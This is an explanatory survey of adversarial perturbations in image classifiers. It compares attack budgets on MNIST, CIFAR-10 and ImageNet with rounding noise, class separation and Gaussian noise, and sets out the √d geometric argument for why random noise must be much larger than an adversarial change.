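# Natural noise and adversarial perturbation size in image classification

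## Adversarial perturbations and the kinds of noise they are compared with

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A person comparing the two versions usually sees no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks.

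Adversarial perturbations are puzzling because they cause far more errors than random noise, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The network made no errors on its training images, but adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made it mislabel all of them. Random noise about five times as large, 0.3 per pixel, caused errors on only 5%. In another demonstration, the noise had a typical size of 1, the full range from black to white. People could hardly read those digits, but 51% were still labelled correctly.

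Comparing the two sizes properly takes some care, because "size" and "noise" each have several meanings in this literature.

### Classifiers, errors and distances

A classifier assigns a label to every possible image. A neural network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two classes tie for the highest score.

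The error set contains all inputs that the classifier mislabels, including misclassified test images and a vast number of images that nobody has taken. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses "adversarial examples" to mean simply the points of this set that lie close to a clean image. The fooling distance of an image is its distance to the nearest point of the error set, so it is zero for an image that the classifier already gets wrong.

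An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget, which is the share whose fooling distance exceeds ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 defended networks on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. So for about 18 images in every 100, the network is right on the original but wrong on some version that looks much the same.

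A single robust accuracy figure describes a defence at only one perturbation budget, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that moving ε away from the leaderboard's value changes the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in one norm. Fooling distances are more useful for comparisons with natural variation because they don't depend on a chosen budget.

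### Measuring the size of a change

If an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel image by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is its Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.1. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, by 0.2, the ℓ2 norm is still 0.2 but the ℓ∞ norm doubles to 0.2. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, while a limit on the ℓ2 norm restricts the total change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in one.

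In an image with d values, a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm ε has an ℓ2 norm between ε, if only one value changes, and ε√d, if every value changes by ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

Nearly all the measurements come from three datasets. MNIST contains grey-scale digits of 28 × 28 pixels. Most of those pixels are completely black or completely white (*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, 2018). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, so an image has 3,072 values. ImageNet contains larger photographs of many sizes, which researchers commonly crop or shrink to 224 × 224. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1. This is why some budgets are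 written as fractions such as 8/255, which equals eight steps on the original scale.

| Dataset | Image size | Values (d) | √d | ℓ2 length of a 0.1 change in every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet (cropped) | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 38.8 |

Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are easy to misread. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, both conventional values. Although 8/255 is the much smaller number, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget.

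### Searching for the nearest error

Nobody can compute the fooling distance of a large network exactly, so researchers search for errors, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the clean image or a random point near it and computes how the network's loss depends on each pixel value. The loss is a number that grows as the right label becomes less probable. PGD moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back to the closest point within the budget and the 0-to-1 range, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the work most often cited for PGD, also replaces the original images with perturbed ones during training, which is called adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the standard test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse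 Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which needs the network's outputs but no gradients. If any of these searches finds an error at distance 0.5, the fooling distance is at most 0.5, but the search may have missed a closer error. A search that finds no error does not prove that none exists.

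Weak searches for adversarial perturbations have made classifiers seem much more robust than they are. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. In one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD had no direction to follow and the network looked robust. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any prediction, and this made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

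The gap between the nearest error a good search finds and the true minimum is known only for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and used a formal verifier, a program that can prove that no error exists within a given distance. The verifier finished 38 of 90 attempts in the ℓ∞ norm, each of which paired a digit with a wrong target label. On those 38, a strong gradient attack had found errors at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because following the gradient leads to a local minimum. The small average gap is reassuring, but it excludes the attempts on which the verifier timed out, where the errors found were farther away on average.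 The exact minimum is not available for large networks, so Scionis and colleagues can only compare one set of attacks with a larger pool. In ℓ2, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks.

A true fooling distance can be smaller than the published one but never larger. Evidence that a network fails at very small perturbations is therefore solid, but evidence that it withstands perturbations up to some size is weaker if the attack misses smaller perturbations that would fool it.

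### What writers mean by noise

Four different things go by the name of noise in this field, and only three of them are changes to pixels.

Measurement noise is random error in the pixel values. It comes from imperfections in camera sensors and scanners, and from rounding each value to one of 256 whole numbers for storage. If someone photographs a motionless scene twice, the difference between the two files is measurement noise.

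Within-class variation is the differences among images that share a label. One person's 3 leans to the right and another's has a flat top, but neither is a mistake. In the best-known theorem on this subject, the "natural noise level" σ_k bounds how widely the images of class k spread in any direction. The word "noise" can mislead, because the spread includes every difference in handwriting, pose and lighting as well as sensor error.

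Label noise affects the labels rather than the images. If two careful people read the same smudged digit as a 4 and as a 9, the image does not determine the label, and no classifier can agree with both. Because label noise is a proportion of labels and has no length in pixel space, it cannot be compared directly with ε.

To test a classifier with Gaussian noise, an experimenter adds to every pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then counts how often the classifier errs. Ford and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Real cameras produce messier errors than this artificial noise, but experimenters can calculate the length of Gaussian noise in advance.

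The squared ℓ2 length of Gaussian noise is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean σ², so its mean is dσ² and the typical length is σ√d. The length varies by only about 0.7σ, whatever the dimension. For σ = 0.1 on MNIST, this gives 2.8, plus or minus about 0.07. Nearly all noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about σ√d around it. Changing every value by σ gives exactly the same length, so the last column of the table above also applies to Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues give 5.54.

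In the early MNIST experiments, adversarial perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of about 1.6 fooled the network every time, while random perturbations with a norm of 8.4 fooled it 5% of the time. The factor √d explains much of that gap.

Noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them to this range shortens the perturbation, which can distort such comparisons. On MNIST, most pixels are at one end of the range, so about half of the noise values push outward and are removed by clipping. This reduces the perturbation's length from σ√d to roughly σ√(d/2), or from 2.8 to 2.0 at σ = 0.1.

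### What counts as a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers were using several definitions of a successful attack without always saying which. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer on the perturbed image differs from its answer on the original. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed image. The second definition matches the error set and the fooling distance as defined above, but it is hard to measure because perturbed images usually come without labels (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). Experimenters therefore compare the answer with the true label of the original image.

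The choice of definition makes no difference for small changes to images that the classifier gets right. An imperceptible perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, so any change in the prediction is an error. For this reason, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, accept the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. The definitions differ for a perfect classifier. Its error set is empty, so no error-region attack can succeed, but a large enough change to the image will still correctly alter its prediction. This is why theorems that use the error region apply only to imperfect classifiers.

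Diochnos and colleagues analyzed a case without images in which the two definitions give very different distances. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true rule outputs "yes" when certain listed bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, while the learned rule lists those 5 and 95 others. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's prediction takes 50 bit flips on average. Causing an error takes at most 6, because setting the 5 shared bits to 1 makes the correct output "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". The learned rule is therefore very robust if robustness means keeping the same prediction, but fragile if it means staying correct.

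Larger perturbation budgets can also change which digit people see in an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST images to do this and asked people to label the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, an automated method changed the human label in 21% of cases and editing by hand changed it in 26%. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. They then tested the altered images on a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep predicting the original label for 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. At that budget, the network agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones, the latter no better than guessing. The guarantee still held, but it kept the network's prediction at the original label when the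 correct label had changed.

A perturbation's length alone does not determine whether it changes the object in an image. Tramèr and colleagues used a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19 to replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. Gaussian noise of the same length, spread over a 224 × 224 image, comes to about 0.05 per channel value and leaves the goldfinch clearly visible.

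## How attack budgets compare with measured variation in images

Most papers that use the ℓ∞ norm allow changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 per value on ImageNet. None of these budgets came from measuring noise. If they had, robust accuracy would show how a classifier copes with the worst error a camera or scanner could plausibly make.

### Where the usual budgets came from

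*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the closest thing to an argument from noise. An 8-bit image file discards differences finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so two slightly different scenes can produce identical files. The paper concludes that a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than the file's precision. In its best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value changed by 0.007. The paper describes 0.007 as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's number scale.

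This argument supports a budget of about 1/255. It also implies a minimum size for attacks that must be delivered as image files, because saving the file rounds every value to the nearest step and erases any change smaller than half a step.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, about 64 times the rounding step. Their justification here was that MNIST pixels mostly record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate variation within a range 0.5 wide, and that people could still read the altered digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* then used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and later papers kept these values so that they could compare results. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is a similar convention.

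The usual defence of 4/255 and 8/255 as attack budgets is that people hardly notice changes of that size in most photographs. This makes them reasonable limits on visibility, but visibility depends on the screen and the viewer as well as the picture, and it has no fixed relation to sensor noise.

Attack budgets also vary from paper to paper. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took 0.1 as the typical budget for MNIST and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet, while Tramèr and colleagues tested MNIST networks at 0.4. The fourfold range for MNIST suggests that these budgets are not all estimates of the same noise.

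### How far apart the classes are

A budget can be too large for any classifier to withstand. Suppose a 4 and a 9 in the dataset differ by at most 0.5 at every pixel. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker can move both to the same halfway image, and no classifier can label that image as both a 4 and a 9. In general, two images of different classes conflict in this way if the distance between them is at most twice the budget.

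Yang and colleagues checked whether real datasets contain such conflicts. For each training and test image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label in the ℓ∞ norm. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form more than a billion pairs with different labels, and the smallest distance in any of these pairs was 0.212, or 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest distance between MNIST training images with different labels was 0.737.

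These distances are large enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist, at least in principle. Yang and colleagues proved this with a rule that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that an attacker moves an image of a 4 by less than r. The altered image is still within r of a genuine 4 and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every image of another class, so the rule still classifies it as a 4.

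For CIFAR-10, r is half of 0.212, or 0.106, which is 3.4 times the usual budget. For MNIST, r is 0.37, slightly above a budget of 0.3 but below one of 0.4, at which at least one pair of training images conflicts. The smallest distance from an MNIST test image to a training image of another class is 0.812, slightly more than twice 0.4, so no such pair conflicts at that budget.

The rule is an existence proof and can't be used in practice, because it requires a list of every possible image of every class. Yang and colleagues also measured only the images in the datasets. They acknowledge that other images of different classes may lie closer together but be too rare to appear in these samples.

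The minimum distance is also sensitive to a few odd images. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, contains one image that appears twice with different labels, which makes the minimum zero. After removing three of the 73,257 training images, Yang and colleagues found a minimum of 0.094. Their ImageNet subset, Restricted ImageNet, had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Full ImageNet has many more classes, and adding classes can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

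A more serious weakness is that the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the single value that differs most between two images. A separation of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 means only that any two training images of different classes differ by at least that much in at least one of their 3,072 values. Two unrelated photographs would very likely differ that much, and two photographs of the same dog usually would too, because moving the camera slightly puts a bright pixel where there was a dark one along any sharp edge.

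The distance between classes should therefore be compared with the distance within a class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie far from every other class and still be farther from the rest of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would get this image wrong, even though the classes are well separated. Separation at the usual attack budgets rules out one obstacle to robustness, but it does not show that images of the same class cluster tightly, with room for noise around them.

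### The budgets beside the measurements

The ℓ∞ figures in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale. The class distances come from Yang and colleagues, and the ImageNet column uses their Restricted ImageNet figures. The ratios use the usual budgets in the first row, not the smaller budgets that Yang and colleagues chose for MNIST and ImageNet. "Not looked up" means this comparison lacks the figure, though published measurements may exist.

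| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget (ε) | 0.3 | 8/255 = 0.031 | 4/255 = 0.016 |
| Rounding step | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| Budget ÷ rounding step | 76.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Camera noise | does not apply (scanned forms) | not looked up | not looked up |
| Processing noise, from QMNIST | not looked up | does not apply | does not apply |
| Smallest distance between classes, training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.180 |
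| That distance ÷ budget | 2.5 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Smallest distance between classes, test to training images | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| Typical distance within a class | not looked up | not looked up | not looked up |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation between classes as three to seven times the typical attack budget. Their MNIST ratio of about seven is based on a budget of 0.1, and it drops to 2.5 at a budget of 0.3. Their ImageNet separation of 0.180 is 36 times their budget of 0.005, well outside the range they give.

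The budgets exceed typical rounding error by more than the table shows, because the error is at most half a step and usually less. If the error is spread evenly between −1/510 and +1/510, its standard deviation is 1/(255√12), or about 0.0011. Changing every value by the full budget then produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm about 265 times that of the rounding error on MNIST, 28 times on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on ImageNet.

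Rounding is the same in all three datasets, so it cannot explain why the budgets differ. Camera noise is not an obvious explanation either. CIFAR-10 images are larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and shrinking averages out noise. Averaging a block of 10 × 10 sensor pixels into one, for example, cuts the standard deviation of independent errors tenfold. ImageNet photographs keep more of their original resolution, so with similar cameras CIFAR-10 should have less noise per value than ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 budget is twice as large.

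For the same reason, the noise figure missing from the table should come from the finished files, after shrinking and compression, rather than from a camera's data sheet. Compression also removes some sensor noise and adds errors of its own.

MNIST offers a different way to measure processing noise. Its digits began as black-and-white scans of handwritten forms. The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, which produced grey values along the edges of the strokes, and then centred it in the 28 × 28 image. In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed this procedure, used it to build a dataset called QMNIST, and matched its digits with the originals. Because both images in a matched pair started from the same scan, the remaining difference between them is a candidate measure of processing noise. It would capture small choices in how software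 shrinks and centres a digit, but not scanner errors or differences in handwriting.

### Why MNIST tolerates such a large budget

Networks can reach high robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, because most MNIST pixels are completely black or completely white. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7. If the classifier first sets every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1, both pixels return to their original values. Only grey pixels with original values between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and these lie mostly along the edges of strokes.

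A network can learn to threshold its input through adversarial training alone. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that the first layer of its MNIST network had largely become a set of thresholds on individual pixels. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found that this network did not do much better than simple thresholding of the input.

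Thresholding is far less useful against an ℓ2 budget. A black pixel crosses the threshold when it changes by just over 0.5, so an attacker can flip 16 pixels with a perturbation of length just over √(16 × 0.25) = 2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4 and flips none of the black or white ones. The defence therefore depends on the ℓ∞ budget limiting how much the attacker can change each pixel.

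Natural photographs have pixel values throughout the range, so applying a threshold would destroy much of their content. Some pixels would also lie within 8/255 of any threshold.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested how much the distribution of pixel values affects adversarial robustness. They smoothed MNIST digits, which turned sharp edges into gradual greys, and pushed CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1, in the extreme case making every value one or the other. When they trained and tested networks on the altered datasets, ordinary accuracy stayed comparable, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell on smoothed MNIST and rose on the CIFAR-10 images with more extreme values.

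The distances used by Yang and colleagues help explain the CIFAR-10 result. Once every value is 0 or 1, any two images that differ have an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1. That is 32 times the usual budget, compared with 6.8 times for the closest pair of original training images from different classes. The images still show the same objects, but the budget is now much smaller relative to the distances between them. High robust accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would perform on data with more grey values.

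### Changes within the budget that alter the digit

Thresholding discards faint marks that people can still see. A stroke drawn at 0.3 on a black background is dark grey, and a viewer can read it as part of the digit. This let Tramèr and colleagues change the digit that people saw while staying within the usual MNIST budget.

Their automated method searched for a training image of a different digit that was close to the original. It first tried small rotations and shifts of each candidate, which don't change the candidate's label, and then used the best match to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless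 labelling does not explain the changed labels.

These results are consistent with the smallest distance of 0.737 between MNIST classes, because that distance is between two images in the dataset, and the altered digits contain faint strokes that real MNIST images do not have. The dataset covers only a small part of the space of readable digits. A person can still label an image outside that part, and the nearest image with a different label may be much closer to it than any differently labeled image in the dataset.

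Networks that ignore faint strokes should fail on these images, and the results fit that expectation, though the samples are small. For the 21 automatically altered digits whose label changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 and Binary-ABS, a defence that thresholds its input, both agreed on none. At 0.4 there were 37 such digits, and the undefended network agreed with people on 51%, the adversarially trained one on 16% and Binary-ABS on 8%.

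A smaller training budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the training budget rose. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test digits are as clean as the training digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can learn shortcuts that work on such data and are hard for an attacker to disturb. For example, the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, although it is not what makes the digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the training digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large attack budgets still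 did worse than the undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits by changing as few pixels as possible, with no limit on how much each one changed. This changed the label that people gave in 55 of 100 cases, and the successful attacks changed 25.9 pixels on average. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so the average ℓ2 length of these perturbations was at most √25.9, or about 5.1. The 0.3 budget for MNIST is meant to allow only perturbations that leave the label unchanged, but it allows lengths up to 8.4. An attacker can therefore turn one digit into another with a shorter perturbation than many that the budget allows.

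The usual budgets for photographs are smaller than the changes reported to alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a patterned change of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no such effect. For CIFAR-10, they cite a study in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably fooled human labellers. Some defences aim to resist changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but other researchers have gradually turned images of one class into another with changes of that size, so a classifier that never changes its answer would make mistakes.

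### Budgets tied to ordinary edits and to Gaussian noise

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 with ordinary image edits, using two standard scores of visual similarity. LPIPS compares images through the internal activity of a trained network, and a lower score means that they look more alike. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and a higher score means that they are more alike. The adversarial perturbations had a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892. The corresponding means were 0.006 and 0.967 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, and 0.074 and 0.696 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it.

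By LPIPS, the perturbation is about as large as a trivial crop and eleven times as large as the JPEG compression error. By SSIM, it is much closer to the compression error. The crop is the more informative comparison for within-class variation, since trimming the edge of a photograph doesn't change its label. It also shows that an ℓ∞ budget describes such variation poorly, because cropping and resizing an image moves the edges of objects, which can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255.

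*When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on classifiers that run on quantum computers and bases its attack budget on Gaussian noise. It sets the ℓ2 budget to ε = κ√d, where d is the number of pixel values and κ is a chosen perturbation size per value. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√d, so setting κ = σ makes the longest allowed perturbation as long as typical noise. A detector that measured only the length of the change could not distinguish the two.

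Li and colleagues support this with a standard bound, which states that the length of the noise exceeds σ(√d + √(2t)) with probability at most e^(−t). Their experiments use κ = 1/32, which gives a budget of 0.875 for an image with 784 values. With σ also at 1/32 and t at 4.6, the noise is longer than 0.97 with probability at most 1%. A detector that flagged anything longer than 0.97 would therefore raise a false alarm on at most 1% of noisy images, but it would miss every attack within the budget. At this budget, a single-step gradient attack succeeded 54.7% of the time against a small conventional network trained on MNIST.

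The formula gives the growth of a budget with the number of pixels, but not the value of κ. Li and colleagues use κ = 1/32, which they do not derive from the noise in their images. On the 0-to-1 scale, 1/32 is almost exactly the conventional 8/255. However, their quantum classifiers take pixel values from −π/2 to π/2, a range about three times as wide. If κ refers to that range, it corresponds to only about 2.5/255.

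Reversing the same formula gives the noise level that each standard budget implies. RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 matches Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. Its ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change by 8/255, and the largest such change has the same ℓ2 length as noise with σ = 8/255. No single noise level fits both budgets, although they apply to the same images. Even the lower level is eight times the standard deviation of rounding error.

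## Why random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation

A classifier can tolerate large random perturbations and still fail on a small adversarial one. Random noise is spread over all d dimensions of image space, so very little of it points towards the nearest error, while an adversarial perturbation points entirely in that direction. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier.

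### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an attacker can match the sign of each pixel change to the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the total the same way. If each of the d pixels changes by ε, the total moves by ε times d times the average size of a weight, so the effect of a fixed change per pixel grows with the number of pixels.

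Suppose a linear MNIST classifier has 784 weights, each +1 or −1, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, the weighted sum rises by 78.4. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the aligned one has 28 times the effect.

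Real weights differ in size, which slightly reduces the advantage of an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the factor is about 0.8√d, or 22 for MNIST. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget still gets the full factor of √d by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned attack on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST. Changing every pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so the fast gradient sign method takes one step using the signs of the gradient instead. With the same change of 0.25 per pixel, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around real images.

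### The factor of √d

The same reasoning gives a general ratio between the two sizes. Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary. The shortest path across the boundary has length r and follows the normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

A random direction can be represented by an arrow of length 1. The squares of its d components add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The component along the normal is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and a random perturbation of length L moves the image only about L/√d towards the boundary or away from it. To cover the distance r, the perturbation must be about r√d long, which is 28 times the adversarial length on MNIST (d = 784) and 55 times on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072).

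The exact multiple depends on how many errors count as failure. In high dimensions, the component of the noise along the normal to the boundary is nearly Gaussian, so about 16% of random perturbations of length r√d cross the boundary. The share that crosses never exceeds half, however long the noise is, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. If only 1% of random perturbations may change the label, the noise can be at most r√d/2.33 long, which is about 12 times the adversarial length on MNIST and 24 times on CIFAR-10.

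Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d result for linear classifiers. They defined robustness to noise as the greatest length at which at most a chosen share of random perturbations change the label. For a share of 1%, they proved that this length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary.

They also measured both lengths for support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to have a boundary with a wide margin on each side. The two tasks were separating 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1, so the lengths in the table are fractions of the image's own length. At the random lengths in the table, 1% of random perturbations change the label.

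| Boundary | MNIST, adversarial | MNIST, random | Ratio | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The linear ratios match the predicted 12 and 24, although the CIFAR-10 figures are rough because the adversarial lengths have only one significant digit. The quadratic and cubic classifiers have curved boundaries, which the theorem does not cover, but their ratios are nearly the same.

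The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The linear classifiers tolerated random noise longer than that distance, but failed on adversarial perturbations about a tenth of it.

### Searching only some of the directions

Random noise moves an image in a single random direction, while an unrestricted attacker can choose any direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an intermediate case that they call semi-random noise, in which the attacker can move the image only along m random directions or any combination of them.

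For a flat boundary, the attacker does best by moving along the part of the normal that lies within the permitted directions. By the same averaging argument, that part has a squared length of about m/d, so the attacker must travel √(d/m) times as far as an unrestricted one. Setting m = 1 gives the earlier factor of √d for random noise, and m = d gives a factor of 1.

An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d) needs a perturbation only √100 = 10 times the minimum, which can still be hard to see if the minimum is very small. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the attacker would combine about 31 random directions.

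The formula is reliable for moderately large m but loose for m = 1. For a pair of classes and at least 250 directions, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that the true factor is between about 0.9 and 1.14 times √(d/m). For a single random line, the corresponding range is 0.3 to 33 times √d. The upper limit is so high because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

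An attack of this kind can work even when the permitted directions are not random. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", drawn at various positions and sizes in an image. The number of directions was about 1/228 of d, which would give a factor of 15 if the directions were random. The combination they found was too faint to see, but it made the network label the image as a pineapple.

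### Why the boundary must be nearly flat

The decision boundaries of neural networks are curved, which can raise or lower the ratio. Random noise reaches the boundary at a smaller size if the boundary curves towards the image, and may never reach it if the boundary curves away.

Fawzi and colleagues measure how sharply the boundary bends by fitting balls against it. At each point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and take the radius of the smaller ball. A smaller radius means a sharper bend. If R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is 1/R. A flat boundary leaves room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

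Their condition requires R to be at least about 5r × d/m, where r is the distance from the image to the boundary. For m = 0.01d, this is 500r. When the condition holds, the factor is between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), apart from the small random variation described above.

The condition depends on d/m for a geometric reason. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions travels about 10r, mostly sideways along the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface of radius R bends by about s²/(2R). With s = 10r and R = 500r, the bend is 0.1r, so the boundary is still about where a flat one would be. If R were 50r, the bend would be as large as r, and the calculation that assumes a flat boundary would fail.

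The limit on curvature applies separately to the boundary between the image's class and each nearby class. No such limit could hold for the whole decision boundary, because it has sharp corners where three or more classes meet.

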